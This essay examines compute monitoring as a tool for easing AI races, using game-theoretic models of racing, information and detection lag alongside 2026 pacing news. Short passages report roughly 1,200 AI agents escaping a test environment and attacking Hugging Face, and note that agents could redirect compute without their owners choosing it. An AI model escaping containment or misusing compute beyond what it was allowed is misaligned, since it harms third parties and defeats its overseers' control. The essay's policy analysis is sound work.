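# Monitoring AI compute to ease racing and warn of unexpected movements

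## Compute, AI races and what monitoring is meant to do

Compute monitoring means tracking the specialised chips behind advanced AI, including how many exist, where they are, who controls them and what they are used for. Interest in it has grown because companies and governments competing to build AI say they would proceed more carefully if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts want a deal akin to nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and a way to verify them. Such a deal would require something that outsiders can count.

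Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast network links so that many chips can work on one job. The largest job is usually a training run, in which a developer feeds a model a vast body of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Running it, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Each request takes far less compute than training, but inference continues for as long as people use the model.

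Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Some regulations use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second and does useful work 40% of the time, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Thirty thousand chips would finish it in a little over three months, while three thousand would need more than two and a half years. Training a model of that size quickly therefore requires a great many chips.

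Developers gather compute because more of it has tended to produce better models. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years and was doubling about every six months when they wrote.

### Why careful developers may still rush

Suppose two developers both believe that six more months of safety testing would be worth having, but each has to guess the other's plans. Each does best if both are careful, an outcome it values at 10. Rushing while the other is careful is worth 8 to it, both rushing is worth 4, and being careful while the other rushes is worth 0.

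Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival being careful. Care is worth 10p to the developer and rushing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so care is the better choice only when p is above two thirds. If each developer is 60% confident in the other, both rush because they lack information, not because they are reckless. Each then sees the other rush, which looks like proof that its suspicion was right.

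The situation is much worse if rushing past a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 8. Rushing is then the better choice at every value of p, and knowing the rival's plans does not help unless someone penalizes rushing. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that label to the AI companies. Nobody has shown which set of numbers fits the companies better. The difference matters because trustworthy information may be enough to produce caution in the first case, while in the second it can only support an agreement that has penalties.

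The fear of being overtaken has some basis. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With leads that short, a company could fall behind during one thorough round of testing.

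The stakes look even higher in a race between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people, could dominate the world. That belief can start a race even if it is false. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments with the same evidence may disagree about who is ahead.

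### Why compute is easier to watch than ideas or data

Chips, unlike AI capabilities, can be counted. A 2024 report by Girish Sastry and eighteen co-authors, which Heim and colleagues summarise, makes the standard case for monitoring chips. That case rests on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, packed into data centres that draw a lot of power, and it is hard to buy or run that much equipment unnoticed. Compute is also quantifiable. A chip has a known speed and known bandwidth to neighbouring chips, so an inspector who knows the type and number of chips and how long they ran can calculate the maximum FLOP they could have performed. Algorithms can't be measured this way, and people can pass them from one company to another in a conversation.

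The report uses "excludability" to mean that a supplier can withhold chips from a particular buyer or take them back. Data and trained models are much harder to keep from people, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A few companies, and at some steps only one, dominate chip design, chipmaking machines and fabrication. A monitor could therefore track chips from the factories outwards, which is far easier than searching the world for them without knowing how many to expect.

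However, compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time and proposes that legal thresholds shift from compute to capability. Heim and colleagues also warn that monitoring compute can expose private and commercial information and give those in control power they could abuse, so they would leave small-scale computing alone. Several of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, a company such rules would cover, and the summary tells readers to keep that in mind.

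### Reassurance and warning

A monitor can reassure, and it can warn. Reassurance raises p in the example above, and there are two ways to do it.

One is to correct an exaggerated fear. A US congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, some of the American hurry answers a Chinese effort that is not there, and a credible account of China's chips and largest training runs could show as much. (It could also show that they are wrong. News that a rival is close behind may frighten a developer more than uncertainty did.)

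The other purpose is to make restraint visible. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of a training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rivals mostly have to take the company's word for this. If an outsider could confirm that no Anthropic cluster had run a pretraining-sized job in those weeks, the delay would be evidence of restraint, and a competitor could match it with less risk.

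Warning is meant for cases where somebody is not holding back, and it should reveal a dangerous change while there is still time to act. Heim and colleagues give the example of requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check who their large customers are. Governments could then spot a sudden advance sooner and respond faster. How early a warning must come depends on what its recipients can do in the time it gives them.

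One system may have to both reassure and warn, although the two jobs have different requirements. A reassuring report is a claim that something did not happen, so its value depends on how much the monitor can see. A report that no large training run took place means little if the monitor cannot see a fifth of the chips. But a developer that wants to convince its rivals has good reason to help the monitor. A warning system cannot count on help from the party it watches. It has to work quickly from partial signs, and it will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm, meaning a warning raised when nothing forbidden or dangerous has happened, lowers p and may set off the rush that the system was meant to prevent.

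### Three kinds of unexpected movement

Monitoring usually begins with what owners report. Declared compute is the chips, data centres and training runs that owners have reported to a monitor, and undeclared compute is the rest. A compute movement is a change in where chips are, who controls them or what they do. Most movements are ordinary business. A movement is unexpected when neither the declarations nor the monitor's earlier observations gave reason to predict it. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

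Resellers can divert chips from their stated destination. For example, a manufacturer might sell 10,000 chips to a cloud company, with customs papers that match the sale, and a reseller might then forward 6,000 of them to a buyer in another country whom export rules bar from purchasing them. US export rules create a motive for such diversion because they restrict sales of advanced chips to China in order to hold back large training runs there. The monitor's world total would still be correct, but its records would show 6,000 too many chips for the cloud company and 6,000 too few for the buyer.

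A developer can build or expand a data centre without notice. Suppose it declares three sites and a fourth goes up beside a power station under a logistics firm's name, or a declared site with one hall of machines adds three more. Construction is slow and hard to hide, so an alert monitor may have months of warning. But it is hard to tell from a building what it will be used for, and the new halls might hold chips for a training run or serve a bank.

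The third kind is a change in how chips are used, without any transport or construction. For example, a company might declare 40,000 chips that answer customers' requests, then switch them all to a single training run over one weekend. On the assumptions used earlier, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. Shipping records and satellite pictures would not show the switch. Network traffic may show it because, as Heim and colleagues point out, chips that serve customers need a constant internet connection to them, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. If a site's traffic collapsed while its power use stayed high, a monitor would have reason to ask why. The explanation might be innocent, since developers routinely shift chips from one job to another.

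Instead of training models, the same chips could run AI agents that do AI research, and outsiders may find this hard to tell from ordinary service. The owner may not even have chosen the new use, since AI agents could redirect the compute themselves. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that leading developers install robust tools to detect when their own AI agents egregiously misuse compute.

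### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Late that month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

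The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. They explained that nobody had slowed down already because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reprinted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that in an international race to the bottom, probably "no nation will win, and we will all lose together" (quoted in Deseret News, 2026).

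Six weeks later Amodei (2026), the head of a leading developer, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down, that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step without knowing what others will do. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that Amodei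 says an agreement in the last step must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance.

His rivals responded favorably but left much undecided. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would make mutual trust harder, because competitors would learn less about each other's progress from product launches. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and find that such hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

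Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

American companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Holland & Knight warn that a court may see such a pact between competitors as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and they think government involvement and perhaps new legislation are needed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing AI development would in effect protect Anthropic and other incumbents from newcomers, and that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to his company. Whether or not these criticisms are fair, they bear on who should run a monitoring system, because rivals who suspect the monitor will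 not believe its reassurances.

By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further on its own. Besides delaying its next model, it paused general releases of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help improve future ones, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Earlier that month, the evaluation group METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years on certain tasks. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,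 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Rivals could check one of Anthropic's two restraints on development more easily than the other. Postponing a large training run shows in how tens of thousands of chips are used. The 14-day rule governs which model does research on chips that are busy anyway, so counting hardware would not reveal a breach. Rivals would have to rely on someone inside the company who could see what the model was doing.

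## When knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer or more dangerous

Developers who can see that their rivals are being careful have less reason to rush. However, a monitor that counts chips also shows developers how strong their rivals are, which can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a mathematical model to conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Later models suggest that this is true only of some races.

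### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which represents its talent, money, compute and anything else that helps it finish sooner. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability 1 − s. A winner that chose s = 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

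A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so it is equally happy with a safe victory by either team when e = 0 and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. In each case they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

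### When everyone knows everyone's capability

Take two teams whose capabilities differ by a gap D, and suppose that the leader chooses safety s. The laggard starts D behind, so it can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

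If the leader sets its safety level s above D/e, the laggard will overtake it. Going below D/e would make a disaster more likely without helping the leader, which already wins at D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on the same rule.

Suppose e = 1, the leader's capability is 1.2 and the laggard's is 1.0. If the leader chose s = 0.5, its performance would be 0.7, and the laggard could reach 0.71 by cutting its own safety to 0.29. The laggard would do so, because at e = 1 the leader's victory is worth nothing to it. The leader would have to cut its safety in response, and both would keep cutting until the leader reached s = 0.2 and the laggard had no safety left to cut. The leader would then win with an 80% risk of disaster. If the laggard's capability were 0.4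 instead, the gap would be 0.8 and the risk 20%. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. At e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can keep s = 0.4, which lowers the risk from 80% to 60%.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely. Let the maximum be 2, so that a team can make up half of the whole range by dropping all its precautions. Narrow gaps are more common than wide ones, and a gap of D has probability density 1 − D/2. With e = 1, the average risk is

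∫₀¹ (1 − D)(1 − D/2) dD = 5/12, or about 42%.

Here 1 − D is the risk at gap D. The integral stops at 1 because a leader with a wider gap can be completely safe and still win. The gap is that wide in a quarter of races. The paper's general formula also gives 5/12 for these values.

### Why ignorance can be safer

If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/2, and each extra win is worth e × s more to it than losing would be, so its expected gain is es × ε/2. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/2. At e = 1 the gain is smaller than the loss whenever s is below 1, so both teams do better by adding precautions until they reach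 full safety, where the risk of disaster is 0%.

A team that knows the race is close knows that cutting corners could win it. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has to consider that it might win or lose regardless, so the extra danger isn't worth it.

The 0% risk is fragile, though, because at full safety a team would gain exactly as much as it would lose by cutting corners. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, cutting corners matters more, and the same reasoning gives s = 0.5 and a 50% risk.

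When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), capped at 1. The formulas give the following average risks of disaster.

| Enmity e | Range of capabilities | Nobody knows | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
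| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but no monitoring policy can bring it about. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that now trains and tests leading models knows a good deal about its own capability, whatever a monitor publishes. A designer can therefore choose only between the last two columns. In the first row, publishing everyone's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%, a much smaller increase than the one from 0% under complete ignorance.

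Individual cases can also differ greatly from the average, in both directions. The leader with capability 1.2 is again an example, with e = 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses s = 0.6, and the risk is 40% whatever the rival's capability. The risk doubles to 80% if the leader then learns that the rival is at 1.0, and halves to 20% if it learns that the rival is at 0.4.

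In this example these effects almost cancel out. Under secrecy the winner's safety is half its capability. Under openness its safety equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1. The gap averages half the winner's capability, so without that maximum both cases would be equally safe on average. But a leader with a gap of 1.5 is no safer than one with a gap of 1, so wide gaps don't fully make up for narrow ones, and openness is slightly less safe on average.

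In the bottom row, openness is safer than secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this and suggested encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep their knowledge secret otherwise. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

The number of teams matters more than any of this. With five teams, e = 1 and a range from 0 to 2, the risk is 60% when nobody knows anything and 67% in both of the other cases, so ignorance gives little protection in a crowded race. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggests that crowding is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in this model, splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

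### When the better performer can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher performance always wins, however small its lead. Research is rarely that predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, keep the same capability, safety and enmity but make victory partly a matter of luck. A side whose performance is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

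1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners in a dead heat, where two equally capable rivals know each other's capability and choose the same safety, s. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. The expected loss is again ε/2, from the extra disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = 2/(m × e). With e = 1, both sides are completely safe up to m = 2. The risk of disaster is 50% at m = 4 and 80% at m = 10. In Armstrong's model, where the slightest lead decides the race, a dead heat with known capabilities leads to certain disaster.

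Solving the same equations for the two gaps used earlier, with e = 1 and known capabilities, gives these risks.

| Decisiveness | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 4% | 9% |
| m = 5 | 58% | 30% |
| m = 10 | 76% | 35% |
| The better performer always wins | 80% | 20% |

In a decisive race, learning that the gap is wide makes the race safer, while learning that it is narrow makes it more dangerous. In an indecisive race, learning either does little harm. At m = 2, a wide gap is a little more dangerous than a narrow one, because the leader is fully careful in both cases but a distant laggard drops more of its precautions and sometimes wins by luck.

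Emery-Xu and colleagues then ask whether it is safer for each side to know only its own capability or for both to know everything. In the example they plot, where e is 0.9 and capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, openness is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At m = 6, a side with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Openness is safer at lower m because luck then plays a larger part, and rivals who know they are close have little to gain from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, a side that knows it is weak is much slower to stop cutting corners.

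High decisiveness alone doesn't make openness harmful. In the perfectly decisive race between moderate rivals in the bottom row of the first table, openness still lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. When openness does add risk, the increase can be tiny. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, Armstrong's formulas give a perfectly decisive race a 49% risk with or without openness. These results are a good reason to be careful with news of a close race between bitter rivals, but they only weakly support secrecy in general.

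### When the loser can cause harm too

In the models so far, a losing team's carelessness does no damage. This describes AI poorly, because a system can do harm before any team has won the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still in testing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's, where the loser's weight can be at most a half. In a perfectly decisive race with e = 1 and a gap of 0.8, the leader chooses s = 0.8 and the laggard takes no precautions. If only the winner's safety counts, the risk is 20%. If the loser's weight is a quarter, overall safety falls to 0.6 and the risk rises to 40%, even if neither side changes its behaviour.

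Both sides will probably change their behaviour for the worse, because each side's precautions still slow it down as much as before but now protect against only part of the danger. In the simulations, the risk rises with the loser's share of the danger under all three states of knowledge. So a monitor shouldn't be much reassured by a large lead if the second-place developer is also running dangerous systems.

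### When a laggard gambles

A developer that knows it is far behind may slow down, or it may become desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a new technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader's level, the laggard cuts corners in the hope of winning. In this second case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in Armstrong's model a tie is the most dangerous position.

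Hostility and capability both affect whether a laggard gambles by deploying its technology now. Suppose the leader is sure to win if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d; otherwise the leader wins. On Armstrong's payoffs, waiting is worth 1 − e and gambling is worth w + (1 − w − d)(1 − e), so gambling is better when hostility e is greater than d/(w + d). With a 20% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, a laggard gambles if e is above 0.4. If its chance of winning is only 5%, e has to be above 0.8.

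People seem to behave in a similar way, at least in a laboratory game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely.

This makes it important to separate information about a rival's capability from knowledge that improves the recipient's own. A report that a rival has 100,000 chips doesn't help anyone train a better model. But if the monitor also leaks the rival's methods, a laggard that had no hope of winning may gain just enough to gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn that even safety research can encourage risk-taking. When competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt them to start using them, which offsets some or all of the benefit.

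In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager examine pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A monitor's estimate of that gap could therefore show negotiators whether a pact is worth trying.

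### Four questions for a designer

A lead measured in months means little unless we also know how long full precautions would take. In Armstrong's model, full safety lowers performance by one unit, so D is the leader's head start divided by that time. A developer that is three months ahead and needs six months for proper testing has D = 0.5. If testing takes only two months, D is 1.5 and the developer can finish it without losing the lead. If the leading American labs are as close as Amodei says, publishing their exact positions would mostly confirm that the race is tight, unless thorough testing is much quicker than it seems. Better and faster tests would raise D even if no developer extended its lead.

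How decisive a race is can be hard to measure directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident the competitors are that progress will be quick and that they know the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast how long the work would take, and the race had become more decisive.

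The evidence on decisiveness in AI is mixed. The fairly dependable link between compute and better models suggests high decisiveness, but a lead of a few months may not last, and it isn't clear what a company gains by holding it. Beliefs about decisiveness can matter as much as the facts. Even a government that doesn't see the race as decisive may cut corners because it thinks its rival does. Decisiveness will tend to rise as the goal gets nearer, so a publication policy that calms developers now could alarm them in two years.

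When one AI company loses to another, it loses money and influence, but most of its staff would presumably still prefer that to a catastrophe, so its enmity, e, should be well below 1. Two governments that each expect the winner to dominate the world may be much closer to 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that even mild enmity can be very dangerous when the race is decisive and the loser can do almost as much harm as the winner.

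Policy can also change enmity. Bova and colleagues analyse a "windfall clause", a pledge by developers to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose e is 1, the winner gives away half, and the other firms consider those donations 40% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32, which reduces the risk from 80% to 68%. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to abandon the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, so openness need not undermine it.

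Accurate information can make a race much safer if the rivals now overestimate each other. Suppose again that the leader is at 1.2 and e = 1, and that the leader believes its rival is at 1.1 when the rival is really at 0.4. The leader sees a gap of 0.1 and takes a 90% risk. If it knew the real gap was 0.8, it would take a 20% risk. If Rendall and colleagues are right, American fears of a Chinese race to superintelligence may be exaggerated in this way.

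Correcting a leader's underestimate of its rival makes the race more dangerous. If the rival's capability is 1.0 and the leader wrongly estimates it at 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.8. A rival that knows the true gap can overtake the leader with a safety level just under 0.6, so the risk is about 40%. Telling the leader the truth would raise the risk to 80%.

Designers have to decide what to publish before they know what the monitor will find. If they published only the wide gaps, rivals would soon learn that silence meant a narrow one. It may be better to publish evidence of restraint and leave out the rankings. A statement that no declared site has run a large training job since March reveals much less about who is ahead than a ranking would, and it gives rivals information they can respond to.

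Armstrong's model leaves that benefit out. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the model is static, so teams never get the chance to see a rival slow down and do the same. In a real race they might, if they detect the slowdown quickly enough.

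## How quickly a rival's actions must become visible

A developer that slows down can't influence its rivals until they notice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model the race over time and work out how quickly rivals must learn of a stop for any developer to want to stop first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms start with equally advanced technology and progress at the same speed. Each firm decides only when to stop developing permanently. In the August 2026 version, they argue that permanent stopping is realistic if restarting would mean rebuilding teams and infrastructure at great cost. A firm's income rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. After stopping, a firm still earns money from what it has built, but those earnings shrink if its rival continues.

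Both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end all their income. The hazard h is the rate at which disaster strikes, so a hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance per unit of time. It depends on the leading technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped advancing.

### Immediate visibility puts a ceiling on the race

If a firm continues after its rival has stopped, its future income grows at some rate a, but it risks losing all of that income at a hazard rate h. It therefore continues while a is above h and stops when h reaches a. For example, if a is 0.5 and h starts at 0.1 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, the firm stops after ln(5)/0.2, or about 8 units of time, when h reaches 0.5.

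Both firms may still be racing at that point. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this at once and stop too, because the hazard of racing alone is as high as the gain. Either firm can therefore end the danger for both by stopping. Continuing would not be worthwhile even against a rival that stood still, so neither firm goes past 8. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a ceiling of this kind holds in every equilibrium. The argument also works for more than two firms, because a firm left racing alone would stop, so the last two would stop, and so on.

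The ceiling can still be dangerous. In this example, the hazard adds up to 2 by the time the firms reach it, which means an 86% chance that a disaster has already happened. The firms accept this because they weigh only their own income against the risk.

Rivalry also raises the ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, two firms divide a prize. If they always split it equally, both stop at about 1.0. If the firm that is ahead gets a larger share, the leading technology ends up between 1.9 and 3.5 in one moderate setting. If the hazard stays below *a* forever, there is no ceiling. Both firms then prefer to race whatever the other does, as in the strict prisoner's dilemma, even if they can see each other clearly.

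### Adding a detection lag

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Detection happens at rate w, so the average delay is 1/w. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news having arrived.

To see what the lag does, keep the hazard constant and above a, so that both firms would like to stop together immediately. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future income (their impatience) and b the rate at which a rival's advance reduces a firm's income. For each unit of current income, racing for ever is worth

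1 / (r + h − a + b).

A firm that stops first loses income at rate b and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices and stops as well. Stopping first is worth

(r + w) / (r × (r + h + b + w)).

The two are equal when w = r × a / (h − a + b). If detection is slower than this threshold, racing forever is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by being the first to stop. Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so slow monitoring makes a ruinous race possible but not certain. If detection is faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

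The paper's values are r = 0.1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and h = 1. The threshold is then 0.05/0.75 = 1/15, which corresponds to a mean lag of 15. Racing forever is worth 1.18. The formulas give these results for stopping first.

| Mean lag | Value of stopping first | Chance that disaster strikes before the rival notices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 97% |
| 15 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 5 | 1.94 | 83% |
| 1 | 4.68 | 50% |
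| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9% |

The figure of 15 is in the model's time units, which aren't necessarily days or months. If the unit is a year, the firms discount the future at about 10% a year and a race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within its first year. If the unit is a month, both percentages apply to a month.

The last column shows why a designer shouldn't aim for the threshold. At a mean lag of 15, disaster almost always happens during the lag, and stopping first is worthwhile only because racing forever is certain to end in disaster. The chance of disaster during the lag is h/(h + w), whatever the unit of time. It stays below 10% only if the mean lag is less than a ninth of the average time to disaster.

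When the hazard is lower, a rival's actions must become visible sooner. With h = 0.6 and the other values unchanged, the threshold is 0.05/0.35, or 1/7, so the mean lag can be at most 7. Racing is less frightening when the technology is less dangerous, so a firm needs a quicker response from its rival before it will give up the race.

The July version requires r to be greater than a − b, but in its own example r is 0.1 and a − b is 0.25. The threshold still seems to hold, because the value of racing is finite whenever h is above a. Raising r to 0.3 satisfies the condition and gives a threshold of 0.15/0.75, or 1/5. The longest tolerable mean lag then falls from 15 to 5, because more impatient firms care less about the safe income that follows a joint stop.

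### How far firms overshoot when news is quick

Even when monitoring is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather stop second than first, because the firm that stops second gets a little further ahead before it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore keep racing past the ceiling, each hoping that the other will stop first.

Neither firm has good reason to wait long for the other to stop first. With the paper's values and a mean lag of 0.01, stopping second is worth about 0.07 more than stopping first, but if both firms delay by 0.01, each loses about 0.075. Faster monitoring reduces the gain from stopping second without changing how much each firm loses for every moment they both delay.

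Fudenberg and Koh turn this into a limit on the expected overshoot, which is how far the leading technology goes past the ceiling on average. For the constant-hazard example, their general formula becomes

1/w + 13.6/(w − 18.3), for any w above 18.3.

The ceiling in this example is zero, so all racing counts as overshoot. A mean lag of 0.01 limits overshoot to 0.18 time units and the chance of disaster to about 16%. Halving the lag lowers these limits to 0.08 and about 8%. These are worst cases over all equilibria, and the actual overshoot could be much smaller. But the guarantee requires a mean lag of about 0.055 or less, which is about 275 times shorter than the lag that makes endless racing unstable.

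### When faster monitoring makes things worse

The analysis so far assumes each firm is certain that its rival will stop after seeing it stop. Real developers may suspect that a rival is a fanatic who would keep racing regardless. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to the constant-hazard example. Trust is now the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational, meaning that the rival will respond to a stop.

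Firms can end the race either by one stopping first and waiting for the other to follow, or by both stopping on an agreed date. Faster monitoring helps the firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it weakens an agreement to stop together, because a firm can continue past the agreed date until it sees proof that its rival has stopped. If proof usually comes quickly, the firm loses little by waiting, and it avoids having stopped alone while a fanatic races on. If both firms reason this way, neither stops.

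Moderate numbers show the effect most clearly. Let r = 0.3, h = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, with each firm 60% confident that its rival is rational. The paper's formulas then give the following values.

| Mean lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 1.32 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 2.53 | 1.81 | 1.54 |

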